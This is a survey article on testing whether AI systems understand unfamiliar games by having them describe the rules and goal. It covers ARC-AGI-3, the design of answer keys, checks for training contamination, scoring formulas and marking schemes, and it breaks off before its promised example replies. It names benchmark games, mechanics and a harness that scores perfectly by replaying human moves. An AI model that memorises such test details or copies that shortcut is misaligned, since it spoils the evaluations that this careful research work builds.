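# Asking AI systems to describe unfamiliar games as a test of whether they understand the goal

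## What the test asks and what it is meant to show

Asking an AI system to describe an unfamiliar game tests whether it has worked out how the game behaves and what counts as winning. A tester has the system play a game it has not encountered, without telling it the rules or the goal. At intervals during play, or afterward, the tester asks what is going on and what a player has to do to win. The tester marks the reply against an answer key, a list of the game's rules and its goal written before asking. The reply is usually a few sentences of English, though some researchers have the system write a computer program that behaves like the game.

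The games tend to be small and abstract. Much of the work from 2026 uses ARC-AGI-3, a collection of turn-based puzzle games. The player sees a 64×64 grid of coloured cells, acts with a few keys and sometimes a mouse click, and is not told the objective. The ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), which introduced the collection, reports that people can solve most of the games in a few minutes.

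A run of such a game already yields a score and a full record of the moves, but neither shows how the player understood the game. In *How Humans Learn Unfamiliar Worlds*, Liu, Warrier and colleagues (2026) recorded people thinking aloud while they played ARC-AGI-3. They explain that the moves alone were not enough, because a player who keeps pushing an object may be experimenting, carrying out a solution, or stuck on a false belief. The description is meant to reveal the player's theory of the game.

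### Where the idea comes from

The test grew out of research on how quickly people pick up new games. *Assessing Adaptive World Models in Machines with Novel Games* (Ying, Collins and colleagues, 2025) points to experiments published by Tsividis and colleagues in 2021, in which players had a few keys and no verbal instructions and generally learned each game within minutes. Tsividis and colleagues compared people with learning programs by how many levels each passed for a given amount of exploration, and by where on the screen each went. People headed for places that would teach them something about the game, while DDQN, a standard reinforcement-learning program, wandered.

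Ying and colleagues want AI systems to face the same kind of trial, with an endless supply of new games, and they want testers to examine what the system has learned as well as its score. The method depends on the system. If a system writes its theory of the game as a program, testers can read it. With a neural network, researchers can search the internal activations for features that track the game's mechanics. If a model can converse, they suggest asking it about the mechanics at several levels of abstraction, from general principles, such as whether objects persist when out of sight, to particular facts, such as the mass of one object.

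The suggestion takes up a few sentences of a long position paper, which reports no test of it. According to the paper, measuring how well a system has inferred hidden rules, separately from whether it wins, is also still an open problem. Some later studies asked people much the same question. Battleday, Sandbrink and colleagues (2026) had human players of *DiG-bench*, a set of 70 short text games with hidden rules, describe in free text after each game how they thought it worked.

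### Dynamics, goal and world model

A player of such a game has two things to discover. The *dynamics* are the game's rules of cause and effect, that is, how its state changes after each action. One rule of the dynamics, stated as a condition and an effect, is a *mechanism*: if the player presses left and the cell to the left is clear, the player moves one cell left. The *goal* is the condition that counts as winning the game or finishing a level. Skoutnev, Acharya and colleagues (2026), in *Twin*, write the two as a pair of functions, which in plain notation are:

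- T(state, action) → next state
- R(state) → yes or no

T is the dynamics and R is the goal. The player sees the states and chooses the actions, and nobody gives it either function. A *novel game* is one whose dynamics, goal or both the system has not met before and is not told. (How different a game has to be to count as new is a hard question in its own right.)

A *world model* is whatever a player holds, in any form, that lets it predict how the game will respond. Ying and colleagues define it as an internal representation of an environment's dynamics, rules, objects and causal relations, while Liu, Warrier and colleagues also include the goal. The narrower definition is more useful for testing because a player can correctly predict the result of every move and still not know how to win.

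A *description* is the system's account of the game's dynamics and goal, in words or in code. It is evidence about the system's world model, but it can be poor evidence. In *Situation Perception*, Yuan and Chua (2026) remark that being able to describe a falling apple is not the same as having an internal simulator that constrains what one does next. Their position paper also proposes a test of inferring a new game's rules without a manual. What "understanding" requires beyond a working world model depends on one's theory of understanding.

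Skoutnev and colleagues explain why the goal is usually harder to find than the rules. Every action gives the player another example of how the game changes (T), but the test for the goal (R) returns a yes only when a level ends. Their system, Twin, writes the game as a Python program and may not make a scored move until that program reproduces every transition seen so far. Even so, the first goal it proposed was correct on 156 of the 179 ARC-AGI-3 levels it cleared, and it had to find the goal by search on the other 23.

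### An example game

In a toy game that illustrates the difference, the arrow keys move a blue square (B) around a 5×5 grid. Walls (#) block the square, and touching the yellow tile (Y) removes that tile. The level ends when the square reaches the grey tile (G) after removing the yellow one.

```
Level 1          Level 2

B . . . Y        B . . . .
# # # # .        . # # . .
# # # # .        . # . G .
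# # # # .        . . . . .
# # # # G        Y . . . .
```

In level 1, the only route to the grey tile is eight moves long and crosses yellow. A player who follows it wins, having seen eight examples of T but only one positive example of R. That example fits the true goal, but it fits "reach the grey tile" and "reach the bottom right corner" equally well. Level 2 distinguishes between these theories. Grey is five moves away, three right and two down, and yellow is off that route. A player who thinks the goal is "reach the grey tile" walks there, and nothing happens. The shortest winning route goes down to yellow first and takes nine moves.

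The two levels also show that "unseen" has two senses. A game can be unseen because it was absent from the system's training. Skoutnev and colleagues infer this from dates, since the public ARC-AGI-3 games came out in March 2026 and the training data of their base model, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, stops in February. A *move* can also be unseen, because the player has not yet tried it in that situation. In level 1, the player cannot stand on grey while yellow is still on the board, so whatever a player says about that case after level 1 is a prediction. As its designers point out, Twin's replay check establishes that the program fits what has already happened, but not that it is right about states nobody has visited.

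A tester needs to consider both senses of "unfamiliar", because a game may be entirely new to a system even when every question concerns moves the system has already watched. Players sometimes describe untried moves correctly, but not often. Liu, Warrier and colleagues compared when a player first recognised each mechanism with when that mechanism first operated. Recognition came first in 57 of 1,425 cases (4.0%) for people, and in 7.3% to 11.3% of cases for the five AI configurations they compared. They attribute the human cases to prior knowledge. A player who anticipates a rule may have met one like it elsewhere, so the game may not be entirely new to that player.

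### Tests that state the rules

An older line of work gives the system the rules and asks it to play by them. In general game playing competitions, programs receive the rules of a game in a formal language before playing each other. Scientific American's *Truly Intelligent AI Could Play by the Rules, No Matter How Strange* proposes a version in ordinary English, the "Gardner test", named after the puzzle writer Martin Gardner. The system doesn't know the rules until the game begins, and it fails if it breaks one. Such a test measures whether a system can follow rules but not whether it could have found them.

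For some models, almost all the difficulty lies in finding the rules. Battleday and colleagues found that Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro beat 18 of their 70 games without the rules, and 69 when given a short statement of the dynamics and win condition, with no hints on strategy. In *Witness* (2026), a study of puzzle games with hidden rules, the researchers wrote a card stating the rules for each of eight games. The cards raised the score of Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 by 34.1 points to a near-perfect 97.8, but a second model still struggled with the card in its prompt. A low score on a game with hidden rules may therefore mean either that the system never found the rules or that it found them and could not use them.

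### Four possible results

A description can be right or wrong, and the play that goes with it can succeed or fail. Each combination invites a quick conclusion.

| Description | Play | In the example game | What a tester is tempted to conclude |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Succeeds | "Remove yellow, then stand on grey"; clears both levels | The system understands the game |
| Right | Fails | The same words, but it never clears level 2 | The words are empty |
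| Wrong | Succeeds | "Reach the grey tile"; clears level 1 | The system understands the game and explains it badly |
| Wrong | Fails | "Reach the grey tile"; waits on grey in level 2 | The system cannot learn games like this |

A model can clear a level while describing the game wrongly. *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*, the ARC Prize Foundation's May 2026 review of 160 runs by the two models, has a clear example. Anthropic's Opus 4.7 cleared the first level of a game with the identifier ka59 in 37 actions, on the theory that a click teleports the active character. The theory was false, but the level was forgiving enough to clear anyway. Level 2 required the real mechanism, which involves matching shapes and pushing, but the model kept clicking targets to "fill" them and never recovered. A tester who saw only the level 1 result would have wrongly concluded that the model understood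 the game.

A system may not need a theory of the game to win. *Graph-Based Exploration for ARC-AGI-3 Interactive Reasoning Tasks* (Rudakov, Shock and Cowley, 2025) describes a program that explores a game's states systematically without learning anything. It solved a median of 30 of the 52 levels in the preview version of ARC-AGI-3. The benchmark's designers accept that even random key presses will sometimes clear a first level.

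The opposite mismatch, in which a model describes a game correctly but fails to play it well, is also common and has more than one cause. In *LongPuzzleBench*, Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-5.6 Sol a card with the rules of six puzzle games and questioned it as it played. The card raised the share of rules the model stated correctly from 43% to 88%, but the share of levels it completed rose only from 50% to 60%. In 16 sessions the model stated every rule correctly at the last questioning, yet in seven of those it still left levels unsolved. Their explanation is that a rule covers one move, whereas a solution depends on how a series of moves affects later options. In one of the games, a screw needs an empty hole to go into. A player can know this and still not see that filling the last hole ends the level. It is open to dispute whether that is a failure to understand the game or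 only a failure to plan, so a tester should decide how to count it before looking at the results.

In other cases, the model may understand the rules but fail to carry them out. In *ICLWorld*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) gave OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra rules for handling objects with a simulated two-armed robot, as text or as a video. It answered 98% of the questions about the rules correctly but completed only 20% of the tasks. Some of those tasks require fine manipulation, so dropping a block is weak evidence that the model misunderstood the rule. The view that a model's descriptions are empty words fits better with a case from *Experience-Sensitive Game Learning* (2026), in which an agent had to wall in a cat on a board. The agent wrote that good walls close gaps and seal the gateways that several escape routes share, but the cat had reached the edge by its eleventh step.

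Even the plainest-looking of the four results, a wrong description with failed play, reflects the whole set-up and not just the model. In the ARC Prize audit, GPT-5.5 mistook a game about combining keys for the arcade game Breakout and scored zero. The set-up includes the *harness*, the software that gives a model memory, tools and rules for acting. Skoutnev and colleagues report that GPT-5.6 Sol scores 7.8 out of 100 on ARC-AGI-3 when it plays directly, 61.1 inside an off-the-shelf coding harness and 93.3 inside Twin. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) attributes a threefold rise to retaining the model's earlier reasoning and turning on compaction, which condenses a long history. A model may therefore describe and play a game badly only because it has lost its notes from twenty moves ago.

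The remaining result, a correct description with successful play, is the one testers hope for and the best evidence of the four. It still does not show how the system got there. *Beyond Answers, Traces, and Efficiency* (2026) points out that on the earlier ARC puzzles, one solver may infer a compact rule while another generates many candidate answers and ranks them, with identical output. A system may also rely heavily on prior knowledge. Liu, Warrier and colleagues found comparisons with things outside the game in 26 of 119 successful AI runs and 37 of 144 successful human runs. One AI agent likened an ARC-AGI-3 game to peg solitaire. When such a comparison happens to fit, part of the description comes from what the system already knew, and the tester cannot easily tell how much came from play.

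## Choosing or building a game the system has not met

A description of a game shows that a system has learned something only if the system could not have given the same description before playing. Most of the preparation therefore goes into the game itself. In order, a tester:

1. picks a source of games
2. changes the dynamics or the goal, and not only the looks
3. removes pictures and names that give away what things do
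4. compares the game's release date with the date at which the system's training data end
5. checks whether the system recognises the game
6. tries the game out on people
7. retires the game once systems have played it

Ying and colleagues give four criteria for such games. The most important is new structure, which means that the hidden rules, object properties or objectives must differ from those of well-known games such as chess, Go and the Atari classics. Otherwise, a system can reuse a world model it already has or rely on wikis and walkthroughs for popular games. New levels, colours or starting positions for a familiar game don't count as new structure.

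If new structure were the only requirement, infinitely many arbitrary sets of rules would qualify. Ying and colleagues therefore ask that ordinary people find the game intuitive and can learn it. This excludes puzzles that nobody could work out, and it gives the tester human results to compare with the system's. A collection of games should also be diverse, because a system may be good at discovering how objects move but bad at discovering what another character wants. Finally, they want a process that keeps producing games, because players soon learn the rules of a fixed set, which then mostly tests memory.

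### Where the games come from

A tester who designs a game from scratch has the most control over what is new in it, but the work is slow. Altering an existing game is quicker. Ying and colleagues cite a team that made 120 variants of grid games such as tic-tac-toe and gomoku by hand, and they suggest having language models write further ones while people check that the results are playable. (If a language model writes the games, it should not be the model that takes the test.)

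The Video Game Description Language (VGDL) makes alterations easier still. A VGDL file lists a game's objects, what happens when two kinds of object touch, and the conditions for winning or losing. Changing one line can create a new rule. The file also provides most of an answer key, since the lines about contact describe the dynamics and the lines about winning describe the goal. Tsividis and colleagues used VGDL games to study how quickly people learn. According to Ying and colleagues, though, games in compact languages like this tend to have simple structures, which may not challenge a large language model.

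Commercial games offer a larger supply. In *AI GAMESTORE*, Ying, Truong and colleagues (2026) had Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 write simplified versions of 100 popular games from Apple's App Store and the PC game shop Steam, taking about half an hour per game. Three annotators then rated each game from 0 to 5 on how much of its workings a player has to discover. Tic-tac-toe scores 0 because nothing is hidden. A game scores 2 if the player has to find out that a certain kind of button opens certain doors, and 4 if the player has to work out crafting recipes without a manual. Games like *Outer Wilds*, where the player has to experiment deliberately to discover the physical laws, score 5.

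The scale is more useful for this kind of test than the games are. The games' average rating was only 0.52, so a typical one has almost nothing hidden for a player to describe, and every prompt gave the models a description of the game anyway. The adaptations also stay close to the originals. People who compared video clips rated the similarity of their mechanics to the source game at 85.6, against 16.8 for other games. The designers wanted this similarity, but it makes the games easy to recognise. The variants that two students proposed after playing 30 of the games are more promising. In one game, a mouse collects cheese while a cat patrols a single platform. The variant lets the cat leave its platform and chase the mouse, though it can only see along clear lines of sight. Ying, Truong and colleagues did not test any models on these variants.

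Another approach is to keep the choice of games secret. Zhang, Griffiths and colleagues (2025), in *VideoGameBench*, tested five models on ten popular games from the 1990s and withheld the names of three, which they run on a private server. All five models scored 0% on the secret games. They also scored 0% on nearly all the named ones, where the best result was 4.8% of one game, so the zeros can't be attributed to unfamiliarity. Secrecy stops developers from tuning a system to the chosen games, but the researchers concede that guides and video walkthroughs exist online for virtually every video game and might end up in training data. They also told the models each game's objectives and controls, so an accurate description would be weaker evidence that a model had worked out the goal itself.

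### Changing the rules and hiding the clues

A game can look new and still have the same rules as a familiar one. In the toy game, a blue square has to remove a yellow tile and then reach a grey one. Drawing the yellow tile as a key and the grey tile as a door would leave the rules unchanged and give away the goal. Making the square slide until it hits a wall would change the dynamics. Requiring the player to reach grey *without* touching yellow would change the goal, but it would make level 1 impossible, because the only route there crosses yellow. After each rule change, the levels need to be checked to make sure they can still be solved.

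Players can learn a lot about a game from its pictures. In *Investigating Human Priors for Playing Video Games*, Dubey, Agrawal and colleagues (2018) measured how much by building a small platform game and masking one kind of clue at a time. The player has to fetch a key and take it to a door while avoiding spikes and a pink enemy. For each version, they recruited 120 new people online, who knew to finish as fast as possible using the arrow keys but didn't know what finishing involved. The rules are the same in all the versions below except the one with the odd ladders.

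| Version of the game | Average minutes to finish | Average deaths |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 1.8 | 3.3 |
| Ladders that need an unusual sequence of keys | 3.6 | 6 |
| Objects drawn as plain blocks | 4.3 | 11.1 |
| Empty space textured like platforms and ladders | 4.7 | 10.7 |
| Misleading pictures (enemy as coin, spikes as ice cream) | 6.1 | 13.7 |
| As with textured space, but no two platforms or ladders look alike | 7.6 | 14.8 |
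| Plain blocks hidden among decoy blocks | 7.7 | 20.2 |
| All these visual clues removed | 20 | 40 |

The experiment measured speed, deaths and movement, and nobody asked the players to describe the game. In the original version, nearly everyone went to the key before the door, but with plain blocks only 42 of the 120 players did. Players had been using the pictures to work out what to do, so a player who describes the original game correctly may just be relying on them.

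The version with plain blocks is the useful one for a tester, because it hides what the objects are for but leaves them visible, and people still finish in a few minutes. A game with every clue removed no longer meets the requirement that ordinary people can learn it. Many players gave up on that version, Dubey and colleagues raised the pay from $1 to $2.25 to keep people going, and many participants said they could only finish by memorising it.

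A game's name can also hint at its goal or rules, so the ARC Prize Foundation gives each game in *ARC-AGI-3* a four-character identifier and keeps its longer working name private. The games contain no letters, numbers, recognisable pictures or conventions such as green for "go".

### Checking whether the system knows the game already

Comparing a game's release date with the end of a system's training data is simple, but the release date is easy to get wrong. Three of the public ARC-AGI-3 games (ls20, ft09 and vc33) were available in July 2025, when the foundation ran a preview competition, so a model with training data up to February 2026 could have encountered them in some form. Release dates also don't show whether a system has trained on similar games. A developer can generate thousands of lookalikes and train on them, and a new game of the same type will then be familiar to the system.

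The tester should therefore also check whether the system recognises the game. A system that does can name the game and recite its goal from memory, and its answer will look the same as one learned by playing. *Atari-GPT* (Waytowich, White and colleagues, 2024) included an early version of this check, as a test of how well models understood what they saw. The researchers showed each model a single frame from one of eight games, said it came from an Atari game and asked for the name. OpenAI's GPT-4o was consistently good at this, but when it played seven of the games, it averaged 23.2% of the human score. Such a model could probably explain the aim of Pong, but it would not have learned that aim by playing.

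To use the check on a new game, a tester can show the opening frame to a fresh copy of the model, in a separate session so that the question doesn't influence the copy that plays. The prompt can ask for the game's name and goal but shouldn't hint at where the game comes from. If the model states the goal correctly before any moves are made, either it remembers the game or the goal can be inferred from the frame, so a correct goal in a later description is weak evidence of understanding. A wrong name is also worth recording, because the model may play as if the name were right, as GPT-5.5 did when it mistook an ARC-AGI-3 game for Breakout.

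A system may have met a game in training even if it fails to name it. The *ARC-AGI-3* paper gives an example from the foundation's earlier puzzles, which present coloured grids as arrays of numbers. When the foundation tested Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think, its prompt did not mention ARC or explain which number stood for which colour. In its reasoning, the model still correctly referred to 3 as green and 6 as magenta. The foundation concludes that the model's training had covered ARC data well. A tester can check a reasoning trace for facts that neither the prompt nor the game supplied.

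A harness can also give the system knowledge of a game if the people who wrote the harness had played that game. The foundation's extreme example is a harness it published itself, which scores 100% on every public ARC-AGI-3 game by replaying human moves.

### How ARC-AGI-3 does it

ARC-AGI-3 is the main current example of a collection designed this way. The foundation set up a small game studio, which made 135 games by hand. The official prompt tells a model only that it is playing a game, that it should win, and how to submit an action.

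Each game had to differ from existing video games and from the rest of the collection. To check for similarity within the collection, the designers asked whether a single program could solve two games while being at least 50% shorter than two separate solution programs combined. If so, the games were probably too similar. This lenient test will catch near-copies but may miss games that are similar but not nearly identical. If both separate programs are already as short as possible, the joint program can't be shorter than the longer of the two, because it must also solve the harder game. It can therefore reach the 50% mark only if one program solves both games unchanged.

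The games come in levels, and the first is a tutorial. Random play has a 1 in 355 chance of clearing the first level of ls20, whereas the general limit for a level was 1 in 10,000. Every game has several mechanisms, and later levels require the player to combine what earlier ones taught. Rudakov and colleagues report that in the 2025 preview each new level also introduced new mechanics. A description that is complete after level 1 may be missing half the rules by level 5, so a tester has to note which level the player had reached.

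For a human reference, ten members of the public tried each game once, without instructions, and the studio considered a game for inclusion only if at least two of them finished every level. The foundation's statement that humans can solve 100% of the games means only that every game met this threshold, and a given person might well fail a given game. A total of 486 people tried 414 candidate games, and the median attempt lasted 7.4 minutes. When many players got stuck on the same level, the designers watched the replays to find out whether a mechanism was unclear. A pilot for a description test should also ask the people who finished to state the rules and the goal. If their accounts conflict, the game may be too ambiguous for marking anyone's description.

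The foundation published 25 of the games and held back 110. Of those, 55 are "semi-private", for testing models that run on their developers' own servers, and 55 are fully private, for the annual competition. The held-back games are harder, and the foundation deliberately made them unlike the public ones so that practice on the public set helps less. It never puts public-set scores on its official leaderboard. *Schema* (2026), a study of agents that write programs to model unknown environments, uses the 25 public games, which have 183 levels in total, because the other sets are not open for general academic use.

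Testing a hosted model means sending it the game, so the foundation keeps a semi-private set for these tests and accepts a small risk that the games will leak. Anyone who tests a commercial model over the internet runs the same risk. A cautious tester treats a game as used after its first run and keeps unused variants for the next model.

### What the ARC-AGI-3 score measures

The official score compares the number of actions a system takes with the number people needed on their first encounter. The human figure for a level comes from the middle of the field, for instance the third-best of four or five finishers. The formulas are:

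- level score = min(1.15, human actions ÷ system's actions)²
- game score = Σ(level number × level score) ÷ Σ(level number)

Unfinished levels score zero. The squaring penalises waste, and the weighting makes level 5 count five times as much as level 1. (The paper's text puts the ceiling for a level at 115%, but the formula squares the 1.15 and so allows 132%.) In this invented example, a system finishes three levels out of five:

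| Level (and weight) | Human actions | System's actions | Level score | Weight × score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 10 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 20 | 40 | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| 3 | 30 | 50 | 0.36 | 1.08 |
| 4 | 40 | unfinished | 0 | 0 |
| 5 | 50 | not reached | 0 | 0 |

The weighted scores add up to 2.58 and the weights to 15, so the game score is 2.58 ÷ 15, or 17.2%. Another rule caps the game score at the weighted share of levels completed, here 6 ÷ 15, or 40%. The system could not have scored higher than that, however efficiently it played the first three levels.

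The score rewards a player for finding out the rules in few moves and then using them well. Only moves in the game count, so experiments lower the score but reasoning does not. If people needed 10 actions for a level and a system takes 100, most of them careful experiments, it earns 1% for that level even if it can then state every rule correctly. Official runs also end once a system has used five times the median human number of actions on a level. This limit saves money and barely affects scores, but it could stop a slow learner before it has learned enough to describe the game. A tester who mainly wants the description may want to allow more moves.

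### Whether any game is entirely new

Arguably, no game is entirely new. Players already know that walls block movement and that objects still exist when out of sight, and a language model has read about many keys and doors. A system could therefore describe a supposedly new game by combining familiar parts.

Ying and colleagues would accept most of this. They argue that people learn quickly because general principles carry over to new settings and narrow down what those settings could be like. ARC-AGI-3 lists the principles it relies on: things persist and collide, shapes have symmetries and insides, gravity and bouncing work roughly as usual, and some objects pursue goals. A game can be new relative to such a list. The tester decides in advance what a player may take for granted and gives credit for identifying mechanisms that aren't on the list.

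A stronger reply is to build games that contradict what players expect. *Mars* (Tang, Li and colleagues, 2024) does this to Crafter, an open-world survival game in which the player gathers materials, makes tools and tries to stay alive. In the altered worlds, mining stone may yield diamonds, cows may attack, lava may be harmless, and eating a zombie may restore health. The worlds contain no new objects, so everything looks familiar even when it behaves differently, and a system that describes such a world from general knowledge will get it wrong. A program checks that each world's chain of tasks has no deadlocks, such as a pickaxe that requires wood when getting wood requires the pickaxe.

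Tang and colleagues tested agents built on OpenAI's GPT-4 in seven altered worlds. All the agents did worse than in ordinary Crafter, by an amount that depended on which rules had changed and how many. Misplaced common sense is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because the scores of two reinforcement-learning programs, PPO and DreamerV3, fell too. Both programs started with no information about cows or lava and were trained separately in each world for a million steps, so some of the altered worlds are probably just harder to survive in.

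A game that contradicts a model's expectations can also become familiar. Other papers, including *WALL-E 2.0* (2025), have used Mars, and a model that has read about it may come to expect strange rules whenever it sees a Crafter-like world. But Mars can produce new combinations of changes, so a player can know that the rules are odd without knowing which ones apply.

Mars also keeps the goal of ordinary Crafter. The agent knows from the start which achievements it has to unlock, so Mars tests only its account of the dynamics. To contradict expectations about the goal, a tester would have to write a win condition that goes against appearances, such as a game in which the player loses by collecting the coins. People would find that hard too. In the experiment by Dubey and colleagues, players took 6.1 minutes with misleading pictures and 4.3 minutes with plain blocks, so the fair comparison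 for a system is with people who played the same misleading version.

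## Writing the answer key and marking a description against it

A tester should finish the answer key before asking the system anything, because testers can easily read the right rules into a fluent answer. "Pick up the item, then head for the exit" sounds like a fair summary of the toy game, but it doesn't identify either tile. With the key already written, the tester has to find each rule in the answer or record that it is missing.

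The marking scheme should be ready in advance too. *TactiNavi* (2026), a study of an AI game coach, chose its scheme using one batch of material and kept it unchanged for all later comparisons. An answer will sometimes contain a true rule that the tester overlooked. The tester can then confirm the rule in the game, add it to the key and re-mark every earlier answer.

### Mechanisms as conditions and effects

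Liu and colleagues needed an answer key for their recordings of people thinking aloud, so they catalogued the mechanisms players can discover in the 25 public ARC-AGI-3 games. They listed 354. Players need 320 of them to finish the games, or about 13 per game. The other 34 are optional and include ways of failing and the effect of the undo key.

Every mechanism has the same form, which in plain notation is:

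- if C(state, action) is true, then V becomes E(state, action)

C is the condition, V is the part of the game the mechanism changes, and E is its new value. In the game BP35, for example, clicking a green support (C) changes the support (V) from present to absent (E). Another mechanism in the same game moves the player up if gravity points up and the cell above is clear. This form makes partial knowledge easy to spot, since a player may have noticed that supports vanish without realising that a click causes it.

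A score depends on how finely the tester divides the rules. Each entry in the catalogue must be able to change what a player predicts, does or considers risky, independently of the other entries. If one event in the game's code has two effects that matter separately, each effect gets its own entry. Liu and colleagues left out cosmetic changes, steps specific to one solution, and familiar mechanisms that reappear in a harder layout. They also noted the first level where a player could observe each mechanism.

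Two of the researchers compiled the list together from the source code, the screens and replays. The code shows what the game does, and the replays show how much of it a player could notice. The two settled the entries by discussion, so they have no measure of how often people working separately would divide the rules the same way. With a small game, a tester can check this by having a colleague write a second key and comparing the two.

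The toy game has a short key:

| Entry | Condition | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| M1 | The player presses an arrow key and the next cell in that direction is free | The blue square moves one cell |
| M2 | The player presses an arrow key and a wall or the edge is in the way | The blue square stays where it is |
| M3 | The blue square enters the yellow tile's cell | The yellow tile disappears |
| Goal | The blue square is on grey and the yellow tile has gone | The level ends in a win |

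A player can clear level 1 without bumping into a wall, in which case any mention of M2 in that player's description is a prediction. To identify such predictions, Liu and colleagues added code to each game that records when a mechanism first operates, or "triggers". The code compares the relevant variables before and after each action and checks whether particular parts of the program ran. GPT-5.6 Sol drafted this code, and the researchers tested it on replays where the mechanism occurred and replays where it did not.

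### Why the goal gets its own mark

A tester could list the goal as one more mechanism. Liu and colleagues appear to do this, since they record when a player of the game TU93 first recognised the green endpoint as the goal and when the player first reached it. This works well for studying when people learn things, but it would make a mark misleading. With 13 entries in the list, a description that got only the goal wrong would still score 92%.

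This mismatch occurs in practice. *OPINE-World* (2026) presents an agent for ARC-AGI-3. In a log from the game sp80, the agent predicted that its next moves would fill three cups. All three filled at once, but the level didn't end, and the agent then noted that filling the cups was not the win condition. Just before that, its account of the cups would have earned full marks for the dynamics involved and none for the goal.

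People also leave out the goal more often than the rules. Colas, Mills and colleagues (2025), in *Language and Experience*, had people play simple video games and then write advice for the next player. 88% of the messages included something about the dynamics, but only 64% included a win condition. In the game *jaws*, where the aim is to stay alive, one player told the next to win by moving over the purple and red blocks.

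The tester should therefore report separate marks for the dynamics and the goal. *ARC-AGI-3* likewise lists "modeling" and "goal-setting" as separate abilities.

### When several goals fit the evidence

As level 1 of the toy game showed, a single win can fit several goals. After a system clears that level in the minimum eight moves, at least three are possible:

- reach grey
- remove yellow, then reach grey
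- survive eight moves

All three predict a win on the eighth move, which is when it came. (If the system had doubled back along the way, it would have made its eighth move before reaching grey, and the lack of a win at that point would have ruled out "survive eight moves".)

Suppose the system gives these goals probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. The win in level 1 doesn't change these probabilities, because it was equally likely under all three goals. In level 2, the system walks to grey in five moves without touching yellow, and nothing happens. Bayes' rule multiplies each probability by how likely that outcome would be if the goal were true, then divides each product by their total so that the new probabilities add up to 1.

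| Goal | Before | Chance of no win if this is the goal | Product | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reach grey | 0.6 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Remove yellow, then reach grey | 0.3 | 1 | 0.3 | 0.3 ÷ 0.4 = 0.75 |
| Survive eight moves | 0.1 | 1 | 0.1 | 0.1 ÷ 0.4 = 0.25 |

"Survive eight moves" is still possible because only five moves have gone by. Three more moves that avoid yellow would settle it.

The 0.75 depends on the starting probabilities, which are a matter of judgement. The AI player that Colas and colleagues built began by giving each kind of object a 10% chance of mattering to winning or losing, so simple goals started out more probable. The 0.75 also depends on the list of goals being complete, but "reach the bottom right corner" fits everything so far and isn't on it. The zero depends on neither, because the evidence has shown that reaching grey is not enough to win. A mark should therefore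 depend on what the evidence has ruled out, not on how plausible the tester finds each goal.

A player can face the same ambiguity about a mechanism. *Memento 3* (Zhao, Yu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a game in which every wall seen so far is in column 7, so "a box stops at a wall" and "a box stops at column 7" explain the same moves equally well. In the toy game, the blue square reaches yellow on move four of level 1, so "yellow disappears on the fourth move" also fits until level 2 shows otherwise.

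### A fair mark for an answer the evidence allows

A system that has only seen level 1 and answers "reach grey" has made a reasonable guess. Marking the answer wrong would penalise the system for not knowing something it couldn't have known, but marking it right would give the system credit for naming the wrong goal.

Beger, Yi and colleagues (2025), in *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning*, tested AI models on ConceptARC, a set of 480 puzzles. Each puzzle shows a few grids before and after a change, and the solver has to state the rule and apply it to a new grid. They sorted the stated rules into "correct-intended", "correct-unintended" and "incorrect". In one puzzle, the intended rule was to output the colour in the middle of the row. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 instead wrote a rule about finding the least frequent values and taking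 the second smallest. They classed this rule as "correct-unintended" because it fit all the examples and gave the right answer.

Working from text, OpenAI's o3 matched or beat people at producing the right grid, but about 27% of its correct grids came with an unintended or incorrect rule. The figure for people was about 7%, although Beger and colleagues could not classify roughly 19% of the human rules.

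A tester can adapt these categories to games as follows:

- *matches*: the stated goal predicts the same wins as the key in every situation the game can reach
- *open*: it differs from the key, but nothing the system has seen contradicts it
- *contradicted*: the system has already seen something that rules it out

Under this scheme, "clear the yellow tile and finish on grey" matches the key despite the different wording. "Reach grey" is open after level 1 and contradicted after the failed visit to grey in level 2. Everyone who attempts a ConceptARC puzzle sees the same examples, but each player of a game produces a different record, so the same sentence can be open in one run and contradicted in another. The tester therefore has to check each description against the moves from the run it came from.

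Another approach is to make sure the evidence is sufficient before asking. In *HERO'S JOURNEY* (Zheng, Misra and colleagues, 2026), a model reads accounts of past adventures and must work out a hidden rule, such as which weapon defeats which guardian. Suppose the accounts include only a ranger-prophet who needs a large red weapon and a captain-chirurgeon who needs a short purple one. Either "ranger" or "prophet" could then determine the size. Zheng and colleagues therefore supply enough combinations to identify the intended rule. When they varied the amount of evidence given to two models, success at the tasks mostly rose until the evidence was sufficient. On several tasks, doubling the evidence after that did not improve success further.

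In a game, the player chooses what to try, so a system may have left the goal open because it explored poorly. Poor exploration is a weakness, but a different one from misreading the evidence. The tester can record how thoroughly the system explored and still mark the description as open.

A system that names the alternatives deserves more credit than one that picks one and states it as fact. After level 1, the best possible answer is something like "reach grey, perhaps only after removing yellow". Liu and colleagues separate this kind of uncertainty from mistakes. In 79 of the 83 cases where successful AI runs left the goal undetermined, the record included at least one candidate goal. If the key allows only one goal, a system that guesses confidently can outscore one that states its uncertainty. *Explore Before You Solve* (2026) describes a corresponding problem during play, where an agent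 that commits immediately to the most likely win condition wastes more actions the less certain that condition is.

### Marking with a rubric

The most direct way to mark a description is to check it against each entry in the key. Zheng and colleagues give 2 for a correct rule, 1 for an answer that partly recognises the rule's structure and 0 for an incorrect rule. Each of their tasks has one hidden rule, whereas a game tester would apply the scale to every mechanism in the game.

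The tester also needs a standard for how explicit an answer must be. Liu and colleagues needed one to label when a player first recognised each mechanism. They accept a statement if it correctly specifies the relevant cause, condition, direction, object or goal, but matching keywords isn't enough. They accept behaviour only if the player makes a deliberate prediction, test or plan and the outcome rules out the other plausible explanations. Setting off a mechanism by accident, following a forced route or finishing the level doesn't count.

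Their labels also separate mechanisms that a player recognised only in part, could have recognised but didn't, or could not yet have observed. A tester should leave the last group out of the total, so that a system stopped at level 2 doesn't lose marks for a rule that first appears in level 5. Another label covers cases that nobody can judge from the record.

Three invented replies about the toy game show how the marking works. In each case, the system has cleared level 1 in eight moves and then walked to grey in level 2 without winning.

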